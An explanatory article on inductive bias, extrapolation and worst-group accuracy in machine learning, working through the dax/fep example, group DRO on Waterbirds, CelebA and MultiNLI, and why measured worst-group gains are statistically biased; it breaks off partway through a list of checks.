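# Measuring extrapolation bias and inductive bias in machine learning models

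## What are inductive bias and extrapolation, and why can data not settle them?

The most common kind of machine learning model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as the name of the animal in it. A learning procedure, not a developer, picks the rule that connects the two by checking many candidate rules against training data, a finite list of inputs with the correct answers. Usually many candidates fit the whole list but give different predictions for other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes the procedure pick one candidate over another when both fit the training data equally well. Extrapolation is prediction on inputs, or combinations of features, that the training data do not cover. Inductive bias determines how a model extrapolates, so anyone who relies on a model in new conditions has reason to measure that bias.

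A small example contains most of the difficulty. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, took its form from experiments in cognitive psychology. Objects come in two colours and two shapes, and each belongs to one of two made-up categories, "dax" and "fep". Green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps, whatever their shape. Colour is therefore the discriminant, the feature that truly defines the label. Shape is a distractor, a second feature that may accompany the label in training but does not define it. Two features with two values each give four cells:

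| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Green | dax | dax (absent from training) |
| Purple | fep | fep |

The learner is never trained on a green circle and is then tested on labelling one. Dasgupta and colleagues fill the other three cells in three ways, always keeping daxes at half of the examples. The last column shows how many of the sixteen possible ways to label the four cells agree with the training set.

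| Training set | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | Green circles | Labelings that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | none | 50% | none | 4 |
| Zero shot | 50% | 50% | none | none | 4 |
| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% | none | 2 |

In the cue-conflict set, every dax is a green diamond and every fep is a purple circle. The rules "green things are daxes" and "diamonds are daxes" both fit these examples perfectly, but a green circle is a dax under the colour rule and a fep under the shape rule. Two other rules also fit. A green circle is a fep if a dax must be both green and a diamond, but a dax if either feature is enough.

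The zero-shot set contains only diamonds, so shape cannot explain any difference in the labels. The seemingly obvious rule that all green objects are daxes fits every label, but so does the rule that only green diamonds are daxes, because the data include no circles.

Partial exposure adds purple circles to the zero-shot set. The shape rule now fails, because diamonds appear under both labels. The remaining possibilities are that all green objects are daxes or that only the green diamonds are.

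In every row of the table, exactly half of the surviving labelings make the green circle a dax. More examples from the same cells would not rule out any of them, since they all already agree with those examples. Only a labelled green circle would help, but then no extrapolation would be needed. People have firm intuitions about how to classify the green circle, and Dasgupta and colleagues expect most of them to go by shape after cue-conflict training and by colour after partial exposure. But those intuitions come from the people, not from the training examples.

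### Inductive bias

Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote this definition and illustrate it with what is in effect a cue-conflict set. A learner sees a small blue cube that stays put on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that favours colour concludes that blue blocks are stable, while one that favours shape concludes that cubes are, so the first predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put and the second predicts that it will roll off. Gordon and desJardins widen the term to include consistency with the examples. Mitchell's narrower definition is better for measurement, because the rival rules are all consistent with the examples.

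Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which excludes candidates a learner cannot express, from procedural bias, which sets the order in which it searches the rest. A learner that cannot represent shape will get the green circle right however it searches. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives two textbook examples of bias. Linear regression assumes a straight-line relation between features and target, while nearest-neighbour regression assumes that the answer for a new point depends only on the closest training points. If both are fitted to the same data with a rising trend, their predictions may agree well within the range of the data. Past the last point, the line keeps rising while the nearest-neighbour prediction goes flat.

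The bias of a neural network is harder to identify because of how the network is trained. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a score for how wrong a prediction is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that ERM is incomplete, because someone must still decide which models to consider and something must break ties among models with the same lowest loss. In deep learning, the network's architecture determines the candidates and the optimizer breaks the ties. The optimizer is usually a version of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights in many small steps computed from random batches of data. After cue-conflict training, the colour rule and the shape rule both have zero error, so ERM gives no reason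 to choose between them, but the optimizer still arrives at a particular model.

Inductive bias is a property of the learning procedure rather than of any one model it produces. Sterkenburg and colleagues define a learning algorithm as a function from training samples to classifiers, and a classifier as a function from inputs to labels. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on concept learning, also defines inductive bias as a property of the algorithm. It is a minimal set of assumptions from which, given the training examples, the algorithm's classifications follow, and the same set must work for any target concept and any training set.

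So one network that labels the green circle "fep" is only one observation of the training procedure that produced it. Training starts from random weights, and a second run on the same data may end with the other answer. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore trained their networks 20 or 30 times per configuration with different random seeds. Experiments on underspecification examine this variation directly, in models that do equally well on the available data but differ elsewhere. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) equates inductive bias with the functions an algorithm tends to learn when it extrapolates from limited data, and observing such a tendency requires many runs or many data sets.

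### No free lunch

Logic alone cannot pick out the best inductive bias if every possible problem counts equally. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that under this weighting, no learning procedure beats any other on average on inputs it has not seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, each of them tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds. There are four possibilities for which of the remaining two are tasty. Whatever the learner predicts, one possibility makes both predictions right, two make exactly one right, and one makes both wrong. Averaged over the four, the error is one half, the same as for a coin toss. A learner that predicts the opposite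 of what experience suggests has the same average error.

That argument depends heavily on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since under it the six known bowls carry no information about the other two. Wolpert, who devised the argument, treats the weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he concludes instead that a learner does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. He adds that simply observing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use.

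Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that neural networks' inductive biases match real data well. Real data sets compress far better than random ones, and networks favour compressible patterns. Even language models with random weights favour simple sequences. This partly explains why one kind of model works on so many tasks, but it helps less with the green circle. After partial exposure, a bias towards simplicity favours the colour rule, which needs one feature, over its rival, which needs two. After cue-conflict training, the colour and shape rules are equally simple, so something else must determine which one the model prefers.

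Every procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have some inductive bias. This modest claim survives the criticism, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept it. The theorems don't show what bias a particular procedure has, so someone has to examine the procedure to find out.

### Three things that go by the name of extrapolation

In statistics, extrapolation usually means predicting for an input outside the numerical range of the data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the example of weather forecasting, where models that learn from past data do worse than physical models on record-breaking events, which are more extreme than anything in the training sample. They note that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

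With many features at once, "beyond the range" needs a definition. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the convex hull of the training examples, the region made up of all their weighted averages. Prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. A footnote reports finding no earlier definition in the machine learning literature. The paper also notes that when data vary in many independent ways, generalizing at all requires extrapolation, even to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Photographs typically have thousands of dimensions, so nearly every prediction on a photograph counts as extrapolation,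 including the easy ones, and the term no longer identifies the predictions that warrant concern. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests that the same prediction can be extrapolation by the convex hull definition and still be close to interpolation along the manifold, the lower-dimensional surface near which natural data lie.

A different case is the unseen combination of familiar features. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study it under the name combinatorial extrapolation: a laboratory has measured the response to each of several drugs singly and wants to predict the response to two together. Every dose lies within the range already tested, and only the pairing is new. Their method can recover the joint response, provided that the response has a particular mathematical form, with separate effects for each drug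 and interactions of a restricted kind. The assumed form fills the empty cell. Partial exposure poses the same problem in miniature, since the learner has met green things and circles but no green circle. (In the zero-shot set the circle itself is new, which makes it a slightly different test.)

People also speak of extrapolation when a group is rare in the training data but not absent, like blond men in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour. Dasgupta and colleagues treat such data as a natural approximation to partial exposure, but the training data do contain evidence about blond men, and a model that fits the data perfectly has fitted those photographs too. Standard training gives them little weight. If a group makes up 1% of the examples, getting every one of them wrong lowers average accuracy by only one percentage point. A high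 error rate on new photographs of blond men may therefore reflect the learner's inductive bias or the small number of examples, and the error rate alone is not enough to determine which. This matters for worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group a model handles worst, because those groups are often rare rather than absent.

"Extrapolation bias" here means the systematic direction that a learner's predictions take when it extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe a clear example in *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. As inputs grow less like the training data, network predictions tend to drift towards a constant, often close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. The term is not standard in this sense. *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses* (2023) applies it to synthetic controls, which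 are weighted averages of untreated cases that stand in for a treated one. There it means the part of the error that arises when the average does not match the treated case's characteristics.

Extrapolation bias is the visible effect of inductive bias, but one cannot always infer the inductive bias from it, even in the four-cell example. Suppose a learner reliably answers "fep" for the green circle after cue-conflict training. It may be classifying by shape, or it may have learned that a dax must be both green and a diamond, which gives the same answer. Testing it on a purple diamond would distinguish the two rules. Dasgupta and colleagues compare training sets to measure a preference for particular features separately from a tendency to generalize by overall similarity.

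### Spurious correlations and where to test for them

In the cue-conflict set, shape predicts the label perfectly, but among green circles it predicts the wrong one. The link between shape and label is therefore a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a distractor and the label that holds in the training data and fails elsewhere. Statisticians use the phrase for any association that is not causal. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows how much the two meanings can differ. The tidal range and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, so a model could use the sky's brightness to predict tides quite well.

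Bell and Wang reviewed some 200 papers and found that machine learning researchers seldom test for causation before calling a correlation spurious. Researchers use the term for a correlation that is irrelevant to the task, does not generalize, would not be used by a human, or does harm. The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background because it was trained on cows on grass and camels in deserts. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer wanted and is rarely a property of the data. The dax example supports this conclusion, because the experimenters chose colour as the real criterion and shape as the spurious one, and nothing in the cue-conflict set marks them that way.

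The test data determine whether anyone notices a spurious correlation. An in-distribution test draws fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data, typically by setting aside a random portion before training. An out-of-distribution test draws them from a different distribution, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Extrapolation can occur in either kind of test, and not every out-of-distribution test requires it. Engelke and colleagues study extremes that come from the training distribution but lie far outside the sample, while a test set that only raises the share of blond men is out-of-distribution but contains no new combination. For the learner with the cue-conflict set, an in-distribution test consists of more green diamonds and purple circles, and all four surviving rules score 100% on it.

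## How is worst-group accuracy computed, and what does it report?

Worst-group accuracy can expose a wrong rule that passes an in-distribution test, because it scores each cell separately. An evaluator sorts the test examples into groups, one for every combination of a label with a value of the distractor, which this literature usually calls the attribute. The evaluator then computes the accuracy within each group and reports the lowest. For a model *f*,

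worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of Pr( *f*(*x*) = *y* | (*x*, *y*) belongs to *g* )

In practice, researchers estimate the probability as the fraction of test examples in *g* that the model answers correctly, so the estimate is noisy when the group is small. Each combination of label and attribute value is a group, so three labels and two attribute values make six groups.

In the dax example, a model that follows the shape rule gets every green diamond and purple circle right, and every green circle and purple diamond wrong. Its average accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the mix of objects in the test, but its worst-group accuracy is zero for any mix that includes all four combinations of colour and shape. Computing worst-group accuracy requires extra labelling, because the evaluator needs to know the attribute of every test example. Someone also has to decide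 beforehand which attribute matters.

### The guarantee and its limits

The metric also has a justification that does not mention spurious correlations. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, start from the possibility that a model will meet the same groups in deployment as in training, but in different proportions. Let *L*₁, …, *L*ₘ be the model's expected loss on each of *m* groups. A population that draws a share *q*₁ from the first group, *q*₂ from the second and so on has expected loss

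*q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*L*ₘ

where the shares are non-negative and add up to one. Replace every loss in this sum with the largest of them, *L*max. The sum cannot fall, and it now equals *L*max, because the shares add up to one. So no mixture has a loss above *L*max, and the population made up entirely of the worst group reaches it. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore just the largest of *m* numbers.

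The same argument works for accuracy with the direction reversed. If a model's true worst-group accuracy is 90%, it will be right at least 90% of the time on any population composed of those groups. (The group with the highest loss need not be the one with the lowest accuracy, since loss also depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. Researchers typically train on the first and report the second.)

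This guarantee covers only the groups on the list. A group's accuracy is an average over its subgroups, so splitting a group can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A model with 90% accuracy on every listed group may still fail completely on a small subgroup that is not on the list. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) instead estimates the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size, without a fixed list of groups.

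The guarantee also assumes that each group looks the same in deployment as it did in the test. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, deliberately broke this assumption. Among the blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they kept only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO, a training method described below, was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. Removing photographs also shrank an already tiny group, so the change in appearance may not explain the whole drop.

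A similar change to Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, had a much smaller effect. With only waterfowl in the training minority and only seabirds in the test minority, group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly higher than its 90.6% on the original data. Jo and colleagues traced this increase to a labelling mistake in the original data, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". With corrected labels, the unshifted score was 94.1%, so the shift lowered the score by about two points.

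### Waterbirds, worked through

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The bird is the discriminant and the background is the distractor. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

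This training set is close to the cue-conflict set, except that about one example in twenty falls in the cells that would otherwise be empty. These exceptions, 240 of the 4,795 training images, matter because they contradict the background rule, so every combination appears in training, though some are rare.

The table gives the group sizes and a set of accuracies for a worked example. The test counts come from *ExMap* (2024). The accuracies for landbirds on land and waterbirds on land come from *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), and the other two are invented to complete the calculation.

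| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 97.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 80% (invented) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 93% (invented) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 56.5% |

The worst-group accuracy is 56.5%. The average takes more care. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, since a test set with the training proportions would contain too few waterbirds on land to measure. A plain average over that test set would no longer describe performance on data like the training data, so they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set:

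0.730 × 97.3 + 0.038 × 80 + 0.220 × 93 + 0.012 × 56.5 ≈ 95.2%

Counting correct answers directly on the test set gives 85.6% for the same model. Both calculations appear in the literature, sometimes in the same paper. *DRoP* (2024), a study of how to discard training data, plots average accuracy both ways. This choice alone could produce a ten-point difference between two papers' averages.

### What standard training scored in 2019

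Sagawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other data sets. In CelebA, the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), because these words are much more common in contradictions. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

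The networks were ResNet50 for the images and BERT for the text, both pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned by ERM with the usual settings.

| Data set | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The first column shows that these networks fitted every training group almost perfectly, even the small ones, whose errors hardly affect the average. The failure appeared only on new examples. A rule like "go by the background, except for these 240 images" fits the Waterbirds training set as well as the correct rule does, but it misclassifies new waterbirds in forests.

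Later work supports this reading. *FairDropout* (2025) found the same large difference between training and test accuracy for the minority group in CelebA. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the fit on minority examples to a small fraction of the network's neurons, which apparently memorize those examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses inductive bias to explain why networks learn such a rule.

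### Group DRO

If worst-group loss is what matters, an obvious remedy is to train on it directly. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces ERM's average training loss with the highest average loss of any group. It requires a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to one.
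2. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, scaling the adjustment by the group's weight. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are four groups, each with weight 0.25, and *η* is 0.1. A loss of 2 on a waterbird on land raises that group's weight to about 0.29 and lowers the others to about 0.24. Groups whose losses stay high therefore have a growing effect on the network's training until their losses fall. In practice the algorithm uses batches of examples and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

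With the usual settings, this left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1% and raised it by less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the overall result as no improvement, although accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. The explanation is in the first column of the table above. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the average and maximum group losses are both close to zero, and changing the group weights barely changes the training loss.

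Group DRO needs a network that cannot fit every training example, so Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds of regularization. The first was a penalty on large weights, set to 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. The second was early stopping after one pass through the training images, instead of the original 300 passes for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

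| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularization without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. When a network has to make some training errors, ERM concentrates them in the smallest group, where they affect the average least. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds *training* set fell from 100% to 35.7%, while group DRO kept it at 97.5%. On MultiNLI, early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM, but a stronger penalty did not help.

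Models still generalized less well on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's training loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant chosen by trial. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

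After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for ERM. Average accuracy fell by one to four points. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still lists the same worst-group results for group DRO.

Much of the gain on the image data was possible without the algorithm, though. Sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) later argued more broadly for such methods.

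Group DRO depends on someone having identified the right attribute, or one close to it. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels in CelebA and supplied "wearing lipstick" along with four irrelevant attributes, such as "smiling" and "oval face". A model trained with group DRO on the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Wearing lipstick is a good proxy for gender in celebrity photographs, so this is a fairly easy test of how group DRO performs when the right attribute is missing.

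### Near chance and far below it

Worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 6.7% are both bad, but in different ways. On a task with two labels, a coin toss gets about half of every group right, so a model that scores far below 50% on some group must be using information that predicts the wrong label there. Four idealized models of Waterbirds show what to look for.

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Weighted average |
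|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the bird | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Goes by the background | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Always answers "landbird" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.8% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two of these models have a worst-group accuracy of zero, but only one of them uses the background. The other has learned only that landbirds are common. A very low score therefore shows that a model makes a systematic error, but identifying the error requires looking at its accuracy on the other groups.

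The published average is enough to show that the early-stopped ERM model relied mostly on the background to recognize waterbirds, assuming its worst group, at 6.7%, was waterbirds on land. Its weighted average was 93.8%, so even if it got every landbird right, it must have recognized at least 77% of the waterbirds on water. The two groups contain the same kinds of bird on different backgrounds.

Scores near chance are harder to interpret. A model that scores 60.0% on waterbirds on land may be close to guessing, or it may recognize the most distinctive 60% of the birds and rely on the background for the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds on water helps distinguish the two, because a model that guesses would do poorly there too, while one that relies on the background would do very well. The 2019 model's average accuracy of 97.3% rules out general guessing.

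Chance accuracy depends on the number of labels. It is one in three on MultiNLI, so 65.7% there is nearly twice chance, while 41.1% on CelebA is below the one-in-two chance for its two labels.

A low test score also doesn't show how well the model fits the training examples. The early-stopped model had never learned the minority group and classified only 7.1% of that group's training images correctly. But a network can also easily overfit the few minority examples in its training set and still systematically misclassify new ones, as Delzer and Bender (2026) describe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Knowing which of these had happened would help someone repair the model.

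### Worst-class accuracy, the gap and precision

When the attribute is unlabelled, evaluators can instead use worst-class accuracy, which treats each label as a group. It is easy to compute but can hide a spurious correlation. In the worked example, waterbirds are the worse class, and accuracy on waterbirds on land is 56.5%. Worst-class accuracy is about 75% on the test set, where half of the waterbirds are on land, and about 91% when the groups are weighted by their training proportions, because very few waterbirds in the training set are on land.

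Worst-class accuracy has proved more useful for choosing between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared rules for deciding when to stop training if no attribute labels are available. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points over six data sets, relative to the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points for stopping at the best overall accuracy.

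Many papers also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, or let the reader compute it. For the 2019 ERM models, the gap is 37.3 points on Waterbirds, 53.7 on CelebA and 16.8 on MultiNLI. A wide gap means that accuracy on at least one group is far below the average. A narrow gap is less informative, because a model that guesses at random has no gap. The gap also depends on how the average is weighted. In the worked example, it is 38.7 points with training weights and 29.1 with a plain count.

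A model with high worst-group accuracy can still have low precision, the share of its "blond" answers that are right. Yang and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy measures recall, the share of each group that the model labels correctly. Across the models they trained, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision.

In CelebA's training set, for example, only about 2% of the men are blond. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of the blond men and 90% of the dark-haired ones. Among 10,000 men in those proportions, it would correctly label about 183 as blond and wrongly label about 980 as blond, so roughly five out of six men it labels "blond" would have dark hair.

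## When is a gain in worst-group accuracy real?

Evaluators measure each group's accuracy on a limited number of test examples, so every group's score is partly luck. The lowest of several scores tends to be too low, and the best of several methods tends to look better than it is. A published gain in worst-group accuracy usually involves selecting both the lowest group score and the best method.

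### Why the minimum comes out too low

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of eight groups, and the test set has 200 examples of each. The standard error of a group's measured accuracy, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. By chance, some groups will score about 83% and others about 77%. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the eight scores, and over many such test sets it would average about 76%, even though every group's true accuracy is 80%.

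The bias can only go one way. In any test, the minimum is at most the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, and it is lower whenever another group has worse luck. So its average cannot exceed the true minimum. If *k* groups have the same true accuracy *p* and the same standard error *σ*, and their errors are independent and roughly normal, then

expected minimum ≈ *p* − *c*ₖ*σ*

where *c*ₖ is 0.56 for two groups, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. (These constants are how far below zero the lowest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution falls on average.) With eight groups, the result is 80 − 1.42 × 2.83, or 76.0%. With four groups of 200, it is 77.1%. The same model therefore gets a lower score on a benchmark with more groups.

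Dividing a test set of fixed size into more groups also leaves fewer examples in each, which increases the effect. The next table shows this for 1,600 examples divided evenly, again with a true accuracy of 80% in every group.

| Groups | Examples per group | Standard error | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1.0 points | 80.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 1.4 points | 79.2% |
| 4 | 400 | 2.0 points | 77.9% |
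| 8 | 200 | 2.8 points | 76.0% |
| 16 | 100 | 4.0 points | 72.9% |

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) uses √(2 log *k*) in place of *c*ₖ. That formula is accurate only when there are very many groups. For eight groups, it would give a minimum near 74%.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of labels on Waterbirds and CelebA. Each of four groups has its own threshold, calibrated so that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. This rate, called coverage, averaged 90.2% over the groups, but the lowest of the four was 86.6% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA. Most of the shortfall came from taking the minimum of noisy estimates. In a simulation with the same group sizes, a procedure that meets the guarantee exactly in every group had a lowest coverage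 of 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA.

Gaps between groups err in the other direction. In the example with eight identical groups, the best group would average about 84%, so the measured gap between best and worst would be about eight points when the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common measures of disparity all have this upward bias, which is largest when some groups are small. They recommend measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has an exact formula:

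expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' *σ*²

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, adds the sampling noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract a second correction. On a standard income data set, disparities between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one.

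### What happens to a gain

When one group is much harder than the rest, chance seldom changes which group scores lowest, so the measured minimum has almost no bias. Suppose an old model scores 60% on one group and 90% on the other seven, while a new model scores 80% on all eight. The true gain in worst-group accuracy is 20 points. With 200 examples per group, the old model's measured minimum averages about 60% and the new model's about 76%, so the measured gain averages only about 16 points. The measured gain therefore understates the improvement from a method that evens out accuracy across groups.

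Choosing the best of many candidates tends to overstate the gain. If ten methods are no better than the baseline, and the standard error of each measured gain is two points, the best of the ten will appear to gain about three points on average, assuming their errors are independent.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured both effects in prompt optimization. A program called an optimizer proposes new prompts, which are the instructions a language model receives with each input, then scores them on labelled data and keeps the best. They compared a starting prompt with the final prompts of several optimizers and with eleven one-line edits that changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. They ran all the prompts on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

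They used three benchmarks. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups are eight identities that a comment may mention. In their version of MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are ten genres of text. The third benchmark is toxicity detection in six languages. A group's score is its balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two labels. Every group has the same number of test examples of each label.

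To find out how large a gain chance alone would produce, they drew 4,000 new samples from the test examples and scored all the prompts on each one. They then subtracted each prompt's gain on the real test from its gain in each sample, so that its results centred on zero, as they would for a prompt no better than the starting one. The chance baseline is the average, across samples, of the largest adjusted gain in each.

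| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Worst-group score of the starting prompt | 66.5% | 83.8% | 72.1% |
| Best gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by less than the best of 36 useless prompts would on average. Only the gain on MultiNLI is clearly larger than chance alone would produce.

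### Seven checks

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks on a reported gain. The first six need only predictions an evaluator already has. "Significant" below means statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

1. Do the prompts change the model, and do they raise accuracy before anyone divides the test into groups? On CivilComments, 31 of the 36 prompts significantly changed worst-class accuracy, 14 for the better and 17 for the worse. But none significantly raised balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five lowered it. The prompts had mostly made the model more or less willing to call a comment toxic. Scoring each label separately within each identity would reward such shifts. One prompt raised accuracy on harmless comments that mention black people by 22 points, while the share of toxic comments it caught in the same group fell from 82% to 61%.

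2. Do random groups give the same result as the real ones? When Marchenko and Somov replaced the MultiNLI genres with ten random groups, typically none of the 22 optimized prompts had a significant gain. With the real genres, two did. The real groups differ in difficulty, and the genre called "verbatim" was the worst for every prompt.

3. Is the best gain larger than the chance baseline for that many prompts? Evaluators have to compute the baseline on the optimized prompts themselves. On multilingual toxicity, the one-line edits suggested that chance would rarely exceed 3.1 points for twelve prompts. The optimized prompts changed about twice as many answers as the edits did, and the correct figure for the nine distinct ones was 4.4.

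4. Does the same group stay the worst when the test examples are resampled? For the typical prompt on CivilComments, it did so in only 47% of the samples, compared with 91% on MultiNLI and 93% on multilingual toxicity. The minimum was too low by about 1.3 points on CivilComments and by about 0.1 on the other two.

5. Does the result hold for a different number of groups? On the whole MultiNLI test, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts had significant gains. As the number of random groups rose from one to ten, the count fell to none. The examples, the predictions and the average size of the differences were the same throughout, but the uncertainty grew roughly with the square root of the number of groups. Using fewer groups doesn't always help, though. Merging the eight CivilComments identities into two groups roughly halved the differences between prompts and still produced no significant gain.

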